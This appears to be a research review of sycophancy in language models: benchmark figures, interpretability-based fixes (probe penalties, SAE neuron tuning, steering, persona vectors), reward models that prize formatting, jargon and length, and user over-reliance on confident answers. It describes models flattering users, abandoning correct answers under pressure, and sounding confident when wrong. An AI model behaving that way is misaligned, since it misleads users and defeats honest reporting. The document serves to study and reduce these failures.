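Sycophancy is still common in the models of late 2026, though its severity varies. *FIGS* (2026) tested five of them in multi-turn conversations, scoring each conversation from 1 to 4 and counting 2 or more as a failure. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 failed in 190 of 386 conversations (49 percent), but most of those failures were mild. The share of conversations that received a 4, the most severe score, was 21 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 13 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 8 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, and 3 percent each for GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

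A prompt that stressed factual accuracy cut Fable 5.1's failures to 7 percent. But with the same prompt, all the models did worse in a second set of conversations that tested whether they gave users the right amount of validation. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate on that set rose from 5.5 percent to 41.8 percent.

Percentages from different tests are not comparable, because the tests define sycophancy differently and the user pushes harder in some than in others. Counting how often a model changes its answer is also an imperfect measure, because models sometimes change an answer when nobody has objected. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which covers eleven closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, addresses this by pairing each challenge with a control conversation that differs only in the user's line.

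Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A past conversation that revealed someone's personality and views also raised it, even when that person was not the current user. A long, generic analytical text slightly lowered it.

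## Agreement with the user: what changing internal features has achieved

Researchers have tried to reduce sycophancy by changing features in the reward, the weights and the running model, and during training. Most attempts lowered at least one form of sycophancy, in open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Few researchers checked whether the model would still agree with a user who was right, and those who did found that this agreement fell by anything from almost nothing to a large amount.

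### Penalising agreement in the reward

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, left the assistant alone and corrected the reward. They trained a probe on a reward model's activations and subtracted its output S from the reward R:

corrected reward = R − λS

S is positive for answers the probe classifies as sycophantic and negative for the rest. They set λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward across answers to the same prompt.

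The probe was trained on about 400 labelled examples. When trained only on opinion questions, it counted any agreement as sycophantic, so it would have penalised a model for confirming that the Earth is round. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added film reviews that the user had described, correctly or incorrectly, as positive or negative. They labelled an answer sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong. With these reviews and two sets of open-ended examples, the probe classified 94 percent of held-out cases correctly.

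In the main test, the small open model OpenChat-3.5 commented on 300 poems after the user had said they liked or disliked each one. Papadatos and Freedman measured how much the user's opinion changed the tone of the comments. When UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, picked the best of up to 32 comments, the user's influence grew with the number of comments to choose from, but with the penalty it shrank as that number rose. A smaller reward model, Starling-RM, already reduced sycophancy, and the penalty reduced it further. This fits Shapira and colleagues' later finding that reward models differ from prompt to prompt in whether they favour agreement.

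The test was fairly easy for the probe, because its training data included feedback on other poems. Papadatos and Freedman did not measure whether the comments became less useful. They also only selected among finished answers, which tests a probe much less severely than reinforcement learning does. The probe reads the reward model's activations, so a policy can lower the reading only by changing its words, not just its own activations. Long training might still find sycophantic wording that the probe misses. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived has the same form and has not yet been put through the same test.

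### Fine-tuning a few neurons

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, changed the weights of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used SAE features to decide which weights to change:

1. They ran sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers through the model. Pretrained SAEs converted the activations at several layers into dictionary features, and the researchers recorded each feature's maximum and mean activity over the text.
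2. They trained a probe on these features to tell the two kinds of answer apart. A large weight in the probe marks a feature that is strongly associated with sycophancy or with its absence.
3. They passed the probe's weights through the SAE's decoder. This gave a score to each position in the list of numbers entering a layer's MLP block, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. The paper calls these positions neurons.
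4. They ranked the neurons of all the chosen layers together and kept the highest-scoring ones, until these made up 20 percent of the total score. That came to about 3 percent of the neurons.
5. They fine-tuned the model on prompts that contained a user's false belief, each paired with an answer that did not defer to it. A mask set the training updates to zero everywhere except in weights attached to the chosen neurons. An extra term in the loss kept the model's outputs close to the original ones.

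The table shows how often each model preferred the sycophantic answer to the neutral one on three sets of opinion questions.

| Percentage sycophantic | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Language-processing research | 91.3 → 50.0 | 98.6 → 83.4 |
| Philosophy | 90.4 → 50.2 | 98.7 → 60.8 |
| Politics | 50.2 → 79.6 | 74.2 → 86.1 |

Sycophancy on political questions rose in both models, although the paper's discussion lists politics among the improvements. The 50 percent scores are ambiguous, because a model choosing between the two answers at random would score the same. On a separate benchmark, both models copied the user's position less but accepted delusional statements slightly more.

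It is also unclear how much the SAE contributed. When O'Brien and colleagues chose neurons with a probe on the raw activations instead, the smaller model's scores were similar, at 50.3, 54.0 and 86.4 percent. They did not fine-tune a random 3 percent of neurons for comparison, so the choice of neurons may matter less than the training examples. They report no test of general ability, although they warn that it is easy to overtrain so few neurons and make a model forget other things.

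### Steering the model while it runs

A steering vector built from a small set of examples captures much that is unrelated to the intended behaviour. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, used an SAE to refine one. Their initial vector was the mean difference in Llama 3 8B's activations across 50 pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. They found 108 SAE features that were more active on the sycophantic answers. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify each feature from its description, and it labelled only eight as related to sycophancy. They subtracted a weighted average of the other 100 from the vector, then added 12 relevant features that the examples had missed.

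The researchers tested the modified vector by using it to make the model more sycophantic. The share of sycophantic answers to 50 open-ended questions rose from 2 percent to 34 percent, compared with 20 percent for the original vector, and the text stayed about as fluent. This shows finer control over sycophancy, but it doesn't show that sycophancy can be corrected, since a model that starts at 2 percent has almost none to correct. The paper's examples of relevant features all describe agreement, consensus or affirmation, whether or not the claim is true, so subtracting them might also suppress agreement with true claims.

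Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, looked for an earlier cause. They suspected that a model trained to satisfy the person it addresses becomes sycophantic whenever it detects that it is addressing someone. They call the quality of being directed at someone "addressivity", a term from the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin.

They studied three cues that somebody is being addressed: the chat format, an instruction to respond rather than continue a text, and first-person wording such as "I think" instead of "my friend thinks". For each cue, they compared SAE activity on matched texts with and without it, and kept the feature that rose most with the cue and the one that rose most without it. As a check, they removed these features' directions from the model's weights, which in most cases made the model worse at working out who was speaking to whom in a group chat.

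Adding a feature associated with an addressee made Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B more sycophantic, while adding one associated with no addressee made them less sycophantic. The table shows the results of the second change, using the feature for text that the model should simply continue. The two middle rows cover personal disputes in which human judges had found the user at fault. They show the model's rate minus the human rate.

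| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged (%) | 75.5 → 73.5 | 72.1 → 67.0 |
| Validates the user (points above humans) | 50.2 → 41.2 | 50.0 → 25.4 |
| Accepts the user's framing (points above humans) | 24.3 → 14.4 | 35.8 → 21.6 |
| Accuracy on exam questions (%) | 71.5 → 71.6 | 60.3 → 60.6 |

Steering random features from the same layer at the same strength had no such effect. Accuracy fell little partly because Sun and colleagues chose the strongest steering that kept it within 5 percent of its original level. They also found no meaningful loss in conversational quality or in following instructions. Steering roughly halved Llama's excess validation of users but rarely stopped it from abandoning its answers.

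The features existed before tuning but had little influence on sycophancy then. Changing them shifted sycophancy significantly in the intended direction in 112 of 120 comparisons across both tuned models, but in only 4 of 64 in the pretrained versions. Sun and colleagues then tuned a pretrained Gemma model, labelling the user "John". The tuned model was about as sycophantic towards people with other names. In the 9-billion-parameter version, excess validation in personal disputes rose from 4 to 45 points with instruction tuning, then only to 49 with preference training. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that social sycophancy mostly appears during instruction tuning.

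### Steering towards sycophancy during training

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits such as sycophancy. As Lambert explains, these are differences of means that developers can use for ordinary steering. Developers can also use them for preventative steering, adding the sycophancy vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards.

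This can work because training changes the weights only as much as it needs to fit the examples. In the earlier calculation, correcting answers measured 1.4 along the sycophancy direction and agreeing answers measured 6.4. If the training examples are sycophantic, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights until they supply the missing 5 units. If developers add 3 units at every step, the weights need to supply only 2, and the model measures 3.4 instead of 6.4 once the developers remove their 3. Adding all 5 would leave nothing to learn along this direction, and adding more would train the weights to push the other way. The result is less exact in real models, because the model can also learn the behaviour through other directions.

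Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method independently in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or of hallucination (invented facts), then measured how strongly each model showed the trait. Without steering, fine-tuning raised trait scores from 4–34 percent to 89–100 percent. Preventative steering at the highest strength limited sycophancy much more in some models than in others, with final scores of 28 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 60 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and 76 percent for Qwen2.5 14B.

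Accuracy on exam questions varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the strength increased, and the answers stayed coherent. Chen and Arditi had recommended the method because it preserves this kind of accuracy. Tang and colleagues found less predictable effects on refusals of harmful requests. On one benchmark, Llama's rate of harmful compliance rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, while the smaller Qwen model's fell from 20 to 14 percent. On another, the larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42 to 59 percent. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

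Subtracting the vector at run time reduced sycophancy to below 6 percent in all three models. But Tang and colleagues did this to the original models, which had not been trained on the sycophantic examples, so the figure doesn't show that subtraction works better.

Another method, concept ablation fine-tuning, makes an unwanted concept unavailable during training, whereas preventative steering supplies it so that the weights don't have to. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), researchers find the directions that represent the concept, using SAE features or the main differences between activations before and after fine-tuning. They then delete those directions from the activations throughout training, so the model has to fit the examples without them.

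Both methods aim to stop a model from learning sycophancy, so they do little about what it has already learned. They would suit the situation Yang and colleagues found, where instruction-tuning examples and preferred answers both lean towards sycophancy. Tang and colleagues did not test this case, because their examples were written to display a trait strongly and they used no preference comparisons.

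### One feature or several

All these methods depend on what the chosen direction represents. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separated three behaviours that a general sycophancy vector might mix together. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's wrong answer, such as 18 − 12 = 5. In genuine agreement, it repeats a user's correct answer, and in sycophantic praise, it flatters the user, for example by calling them brilliant, whatever the answer. To avoid counting ordinary errors as sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time when the user gave no opinion.

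They computed a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour at every layer. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Llama 3.3 70B followed the same pattern. In Llama's early layers, the method correctly identified only 58 percent of sycophantic agreements and misclassified most of the rest as genuine agreement. In its late layers, the method correctly identified 93 percent.

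The model seems to represent early on that it is agreeing with the user, and only later whether the user's answer is false. This is somewhat surprising, since agreeing means repeating the user's answer whether it is true or false.

Steering showed that the directions also affect behaviour separately. Adding the sycophantic-agreement direction to Qwen3 30B changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and changed the other two behaviours by at most about one point. Adding the praise direction to Llama 3.1 8B changed praise by 38.8 points, with a side effect of 7.9 points. But the praise test was artificial, because the model only had to complete a sentence beginning "you are".

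These experiments mostly increased sycophancy, because the model showed almost none on the filtered questions. Vennemeyer and colleagues also tried suppressing it on a harder set of questions about common misconceptions. Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement direction reduced agreement with false claims from 49.8 to 45.3 percent of answers, which is less than a tenth of the sycophancy. The effect was selective, since agreement with true claims fell only from 6.2 to 6.0 percent, but that agreement was already too low to fall much.

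The separation still matters in practice, because a developer who suppresses praise may leave false agreement untouched, and a single sycophancy score would not show which of the two had changed. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that two models with the same score may need different remedies, for example because one seeks approval and the other avoids conflict. Vennemeyer and colleagues attribute the success of general sycophancy vectors to their overlap with several of these directions. A vector that overlaps with genuine agreement would suppress that too.

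### Whether the model still agrees with users who are right

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested this danger in Llama 3 8B. A user stated an opinion, and in a separate conversation stated the opposite one. The prompt asked the model to talk like a friend and begin with yes or no. Some of the 25 topics were matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs, while others had a correct answer, such as whether the Earth is round. Buchan calculated the mean difference between the activations just before disagreeing answers and those just before agreeing answers, then added it to the model's activations at layer 8.

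On the topics where the model was most sycophantic, it agreed with the user about 93 percent of the time without steering, whichever side the user took. Steering cut this to about 10 percent. It also reduced agreement with correct statements of established fact by about a fifth. For example, the model agreed less often that people had landed on the Moon or that the Earth is round. A test that used only false statements would have missed this drop, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

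The effect was much larger on sycophantic topics than on facts, even when the model had initially agreed equally often on both. A random direction, tried on some of the topics, produced only a tenth of this difference. The chosen direction therefore affected poorly founded agreement more than well-founded agreement, but it affected both. The drop in agreement on matters of taste is not clearly an improvement either, because a model that rejects both "cats are better" and "dogs are better" may be contradicting the user instead of deferring to them.

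Steering reduced agreement with correct statements by only 3 percent under the friendly prompt, but with a neutral prompt and half the steering strength, agreement fell from 100 to 70 percent. The neutral prompt alone had already reduced sycophantic agreement to 5 percent, so steering had little sycophancy left to remove and did more harm. This fits a broader test in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), in which no steering method clearly beat prompting once side effects were counted.

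Buchan's result may differ from the selective steering that Vennemeyer and colleagues achieved because the two directions came from different comparisons. Buchan compared all agreement with all disagreement, while Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement with everything else, including genuine agreement. The layer may matter too. Buchan's steering worked best at layer 8 and did almost nothing at layer 24, but Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement are barely distinguishable in early layers. Steering may generally be least precise at the layers where it has the most effect, though this is a guess because the two studies used different models.

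Buchan found that sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different regions of the activations at layer 8, but the steering direction overlapped with both about equally. The two groups also covered different subjects, such as pets and astronomy, which could explain some of the separation. Individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, may carry a distinction that blurs when their outputs are added together. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses probes to find where to steer a model to keep it from abandoning correct answers, and counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one as desirable. Running Buchan's test while steering individual heads would show whether they allow more precise corrections.

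Other evidence on factual agreement is thinner. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes examples of "forced contrarianism". When asked about an elementary mathematical truth, a model steered away from agreement gave a confused sentence about being unable to disagree instead of a plain yes. *Playing Devil's Advocate* reports a better result with vectors for the general roles of a sceptic and a judge, built without any examples of sycophancy. The best of these achieved 68 percent of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector on a Gemma model and 98 percent on a Qwen model. Neither the role vectors nor the purpose-built vector introduced an error on 16 test facts, but that is too few facts to rule out a loss as small as the one Buchan measured.

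Making a model resist pressure can also stop it from changing its answer when it should. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four small models gave up a correct answer when the user merely objected, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. The researchers first trained the models to resist pressure, without changing any features. This worked in 12 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those it also made the model less responsive to evidence. In the worst case, on a fact-checking task, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often but also corrected itself about 50 points less often.

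This may be because many of the same neurons and attention heads drove both responses. The steering directions for the two responses also overlapped, so subtracting one direction would weaken both responses. Ma and colleagues tried removing the shared part of the directions before steering, which made the effect modestly more selective in some models but not in others.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a similar trade-off in commercial and open models, including steered open models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. When a more credible source made the same suggestion, Opus 5 adopted it only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5, although half of the suggestions were correct.

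## Polished presentation taken for quality

A rater can see an answer's length, headings, bullet points and technical terms at a glance. These traits often accompany quality, since someone who knows a subject well usually has more to say about it and can organize it. Raters and reward models can therefore come to judge quality by these traits, as they can by a confident tone, and so misjudge answers that are polished but lack substance.

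Raters can have good reason to prefer a clear layout. A bread recipe, for example, is easier to follow as numbered steps than as one long paragraph. The preference becomes an error when it leads a rater to choose a numbered recipe without yeast over a complete one in prose. Researchers need two kinds of test to separate these cases. One uses pairs of answers that differ only in presentation, to measure how much presentation alone affects ratings. The other uses pairs in which the worse answer looks better, to see whether presentation can outweigh correctness.

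Suppose a reward model scores correct answers 1.0 higher than wrong ones on average, and adds 1.1 for Markdown, the simple markup that chat programs turn into headings, lists and bold type. A correct answer in plain text would then score 0.1 lower, on average, than a wrong answer in Markdown.

### What raters reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for whatever separates chosen from rejected answers in seven preference datasets, without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text's meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained an SAE with only 32 features to rewrite these differences, using about four features per pair. A language model described each feature from examples, and the researchers kept a description only if it matched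 the feature's activity on new pairs. Finally, they fitted

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the feature's activity, ℓ is the difference in word count and α is a constant. The weight β shows how much the feature matters between answers of equal length. This SAE describes the answers and not the inside of a language model, so it can reveal a preference but offers nothing to steer.

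Formatting had some of the largest effects. In Chatbot Arena, the answer with more headings, lists and bold type was 19 percentage points more likely to win than its rival. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points, while answering directly and staying on topic raised it by 36.

Movva and colleagues point out that these are correlations. They controlled for length but not for content, and an answer formatted as a list may also be more specific. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, so the results can't show whether raters choose wrong answers that are well formatted.

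Some of the preference is a matter of taste. Raters in Community Alignment disagreed more about paragraphs versus lists than about any other feature, and the researchers estimate that 18 percent of them prefer paragraphs. An ordinary reward model trained on everyone's choices would favour lists for those people too.

### Where reward models depart from people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to holding content fixed. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add a trait, such as jargon, then rewrote the result to remove the trait. The researchers compared only these two rewrites, not the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. In one pair of answers about exercise, the version without jargon says that it "helps maintain healthy blood pressure", and the version with jargon says that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

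The researchers made 100 pairs for each trait, and three people judged each pair. They also scored the pairs with four open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork.

Reward models scored the version that used more lists higher in 89.5 percent of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. The models scored the longer, padded version higher in 60.1 percent of pairs, but people preferred it in only 33.7 percent. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 percent. The models also scored vague answers, which touched on many aspects of a question without explaining any of them, higher about 61 percent of the time. The models' scores conflicted with the human majority on more than half of those pairs, although the human judges in that test were three of the paper's authors.

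This helps answer Shah and colleagues' open question of whether raters like length itself or the information that usually comes with it. People in this experiment mostly rejected extra length when it added nothing, which favours the second explanation. The error may then arise in the reward model, even though it was trained on sensible choices. However, the judges compared responses that differed in one deliberate way and had to justify each choice in writing, so hurried raters might be more easily swayed by length.

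The training data contained only a mild preference for jargon. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one of the two answers used jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4 percent of the time. Structured answers were preferred 65.5 percent of the time. Across the study's five traits, which included sycophancy, the presence of a trait correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices on the rewritten pairs and at +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can turn a slight tendency in the data into a strong preference.

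The problem remains when language models replace human raters. When GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the answers directly, their judgments also differed from those of humans, most of all on length and vagueness.

The researchers partly corrected this with further training. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given trait, added the trait to the losing answer, and fine-tuned the reward models on the result. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, mostly through improvements on jargon and vagueness. On structure, disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent because the models now chose answers with lists less often than people do. With only 100 test pairs, that rise could be due to chance.

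### Preference training redone with features

A biased reward matters only if training uses it. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, studied this by doing preference training entirely through SAE features. They froze two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained a small adapter at layer 12 of each. For each token, the adapter reads the activation and outputs one number per feature, which is positive to strengthen the feature, negative to weaken it, and usually zero. The SAE's decoder converts these numbers into a change in the activation. Unlike ordinary steering, the adapter can adjust different features for each token.

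The adapter learned from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using SimPO, a method similar to DPO. The SimPO loss falls as the model raises the per-token probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In the smaller model, a fixed steering vector reduced this loss from 6.99 to 5.39 at best. The adapter reduced it to 2.58, close to the 2.19 achieved by ordinary SimPO training.

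To find out which features mattered, Ferrao and colleagues had another language model sort them by their descriptions. The style group included features for punctuation, lists and headings, and the alignment group included features for honesty, ethics, sycophancy and refusals. The researchers then set the adapter's output for a whole group to zero and measured the loss again.

| SimPO loss | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
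|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the trained adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Adapter without alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Adapter without style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Adapter without either group | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the smaller model, removing the style features undid 58 percent of the improvement, while removing the alignment features undid 1 percent. In the larger model, the figures were 21 and 6 percent. More than half of the larger model's improvement remained after both groups were removed, which means that much of what the adapter learned there was unrelated to style or to alignment concepts such as honesty.

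The sorting was imperfect, and its agreement with a human annotator was only moderate for three of the four sets of labels. Even under the researchers' least favourable assumptions about sorting mistakes, the average style feature contributed about 22 times as much as the average alignment feature in the smaller model and 3 times as much in the larger one.

Ferrao and colleagues also trained new adapters that could not use style features. The smaller model's loss then fell only to 3.90, but the larger model's fell to 2.62, retaining about 96 percent of the original improvement. Style features apparently made it easier for the larger model to reach a lower loss, but were not necessary. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 56.1 to 60.1 in the smaller model. The larger model's rise, from 62.1 to 62.8, is too small to mean much.

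It is doubtful how far these results apply to ordinary preference training, because the adapters badly damaged the models' writing. Some answers ran words together without spaces. The larger model's win rate in automatic comparisons with reference answers fell from 34.7 to 0.2 percent, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.7 percent to zero. A version trained with ordinary SimPO scored 77.8 percent on the same mathematics test, so it must have lowered the loss in a different way. Banning style features raised the adapted model's win rate only to 5.6 percent. A reward model, rather than people, had labelled the preference pairs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the training objective rewards changes in style, but weaker evidence that human raters caused this or that a normally trained model relies on style to the same degree.

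### Removing formatting features from a reward model

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct six public reward models directly, without retraining them. All six were built on Llama 3.1 8B.

1. GPT-4.1 mini wrote answers in Markdown and made a plain-text copy of each by deleting the markup without changing the wording. After filtering, the researchers kept 500 pairs, divided equally between code, mathematics, reasoning and general chat.
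2. They ran both versions through the reward model and used public SAEs to convert its activations into features. These SAEs came from the original Llama model and reproduced the reward model's activations well only in the first ten layers, so the researchers used only those.
3. For each feature, they calculated the average rise in activity from plain text to Markdown, which they call strength, and how much that rise varied between pairs. They rescaled both numbers to run from 0 to 1 and divided the first by the second. A feature with a strength of 0.8 and a variation of 0.2 scores 4, and so ranks above one with a strength of 0.9 and a variation of 0.6, which scores 1.5.
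4. They set the ten highest-scoring features to zero whenever the reward model read an answer. The SAE's decoder then rebuilt the activations from the remaining features.

Most of the 100 highest-ranked features were in layers 1 to 3, where a network mainly processes the surface of a text. One responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown. Another responded to the symbols that separate comments in program code, so removing formatting features can also remove a little information about content.

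The test was RM-Bench, in which a reward model has to score a correct answer above a wrong one. The correct answer has better formatting than the wrong one in the easy split, the same formatting in the normal split, and worse formatting in the hard split. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six models. Direct suppression is a simpler method that uses no SAE.

| Average accuracy (%) | Easy | Normal | Hard | All splits |
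|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reward models | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| SteerRM | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 69.9 |
| Direct suppression | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 | 51.5 |

SteerRM raised accuracy on the hard split by an average of 7.3 points, with gains ranging from 3.4 to 10.3 points across models. Accuracy on the easy split fell by 5.1 points. The unchanged models had been getting some of the easy answers right because of the formatting, so most of that loss is probably not real damage. The normal split is a better measure of the damage because formatting can't help or hurt there, and accuracy on it fell by about one point.

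SteerRM shrank the gap between the easy and hard splits only from 42 points to 30, although Sun and colleagues write that it eliminates differences due to format. In the earlier example, correctness added 1.0 to the score and Markdown added 1.1. Putting the resulting score differences through the sigmoid gives accuracies of 89, 73 and 48 percent, close to those of the unchanged models. The accuracies after SteerRM fit a formatting bonus of about 0.7, roughly two thirds of the original 1.1. One of the corrected models still chose the right answer only 44.2 percent of the time on the hard split.

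#### Comparison with direct suppression

To suppress the preference for Markdown directly, Sun and colleagues averaged the difference between Markdown and plain-text activations at each layer and subtracted it from the activations of every answer. In one of the Skywork models, accuracy rose from 47.3 to 81.5 percent on the hard split but fell from 88.9 to 20.8 percent on the easy split, because the model now favoured plain text even more strongly than it had favoured Markdown. Several other models' accuracy fell to around chance on all three splits.

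The researchers conclude that separating the activations into sparse features is necessary, because the average difference mixes formatting with signs of quality. This may be right, but the methods they compare differ in more than the use of an SAE. SteerRM removes only as much of a feature as is present, whereas direct suppression subtracts a fixed amount from every answer, including answers with no Markdown. Because each layer passes its activations to the next, the differences at later layers partly repeat those at earlier ones, so subtracting all of them probably removes too much. Sun and colleagues report no results for a weaker subtraction. A fairer test would remove only each activation's component along the average difference, as ablation does.

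#### How far to trust the correction

The experiment also lacks a control with ten random features. This matters because SteerRM replaces the activations with the SAE's imperfect copies, and copying alone changed reward scores by about 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. The results still suggest that the formatting features were responsible. A general disturbance would push all three accuracies towards 50 percent, but accuracy on the normal split hardly moved, and accuracy on the hard split passed 50 percent in five of the six models.

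The choice of features was fairly sensitive to the amount of data. In the Skywork model, features found with 100 pairs raised accuracy on the hard split by only 1.4 points, compared with 9.2 points for 500 pairs and 6.8 for 1,000. The Skywork model's ten features gave mixed results in other reward models. In the Tülu 3 reward model, they raised accuracy on the hard split from 33.9 to 62.3 percent but lowered it on the normal split from 73.8 to 63.4. Those features evidently helped that model judge content, so developers would need to choose and test features separately for each reward model.

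The method also raised a Gemma reward model's accuracy on the hard split from 39.1 to 44.8 percent. Sun and colleagues then tried it on politeness. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 pairs lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5 to 61.0 percent. Removing politeness features brought it back to 66.0 percent, a gain of ten pairs.

Sun and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether the correction would make an assistant more accurate or only make its answers plainer. As with Papadatos and Freedman's probe penalty, a policy trained for long enough might learn to exploit what the correction misses, such as the remaining formatting bonus or extra length. A simpler remedy for Markdown is to delete it before the reward model scores the answer, but Sun and colleagues did not include this in their comparison. Feature removal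 would be more useful for traits that a simple program can't remove, such as jargon or politeness, but the evidence that it works is most limited for those traits.

### Building the reward from features

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023) looked inside language models for what they learn from feedback. Some later reward models make those patterns easier to see by calculating their scores from SAE features. *SparseRM* (2025) selects the features that best separate preferred from rejected answers and feeds them to a single scoring layer. In an example based on TruthfulQA, four of its top ten features related directly to judging whether statements are correct, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks".

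Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a similar model called SARM. They trained an SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded all the later layers, and calculated the reward as

r = Σ zᵢwᵢ

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. They then trained the weights and the remaining layers on ordinary preference pairs while keeping the SAE's encoder fixed. Because the reward is a simple sum, anyone can read off how many points a feature contributed to an answer. Setting a feature's weight to zero removes exactly that contribution. In SteerRM, by contrast, a change in the first ten layers passes through more than twenty others before it reaches the score, so its effect is hard to predict.

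This transparency did not make the largest version of SARM less accurate. With 4.3 billion parameters, it scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model nearly twice its size. The two smaller versions scored only 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the largest version's trained SAE encoder with a random one of the same size lowered its score to 68.4, which suggests that the trained features helped.

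SARM needs its own training, so it can't repair a reward model that a company already uses. The reward for formatting could also be spread across several features, in which case removing one weight would leave much of the bias in place. Zhang and colleagues tested editing only on one safety feature, not on a feature for lists or headings. They multiplied the safety feature's weight by a constant, which raised the scores of good answers to safety questions and left other scores largely unchanged.

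## Convincing answers taken for correct ones

Raters who can't check a claim still have to choose between two answers, so they tend to go by how confident an answer sounds, how smooth its argument is and how well it seems to suit them. In conversation, judging by confidence often works, since someone who hesitates may well know less. But a language model can write confidently whether or not it is right, so its tone indicates accuracy only if training has linked the two.

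### How people react to stated doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people to play a trivia game about hard-to-remember capital cities. Players saw a question and the first words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, then decided whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. Nearly 90 percent relied on Marvin when the reply sounded certain, and about 90 percent chose to look the answer up when it expressed doubt. Nearly 90 percent also relied on replies with plain openings such as "The answer is", so people treated an answer with no sign of confidence or doubt as a confident one.

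Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on multiple-choice exam questions. Only about 5 percent of answers to an ordinary prompt contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for one, six of the nine models sounded certain significantly more often than doubtful. Across all the models, 47 percent of the answers that sounded certain were wrong, compared with 68 percent of those that sounded doubtful. The wording was therefore some guide to whether an answer was correct, but a much weaker one than a reader would assume.

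Marvin's overconfidence also had a lasting effect on players' scores. In a 50-question version of the game, players could score well only by relying on Marvin when it was right. In one condition, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 questions. Players scored lower in those rounds and in the later ones, when Marvin's confidence matched its accuracy again.

Zhou and colleagues then examined pretrained models, tuned models, reward models and preference data to find the source of the models' confidence. They identified RLHF as a key contributor and found that human raters were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Raters can reasonably mark down hedging on an easy question, because it makes the answer worse, but marking down justified doubt is a reasoning error.

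### Confidence in the reward

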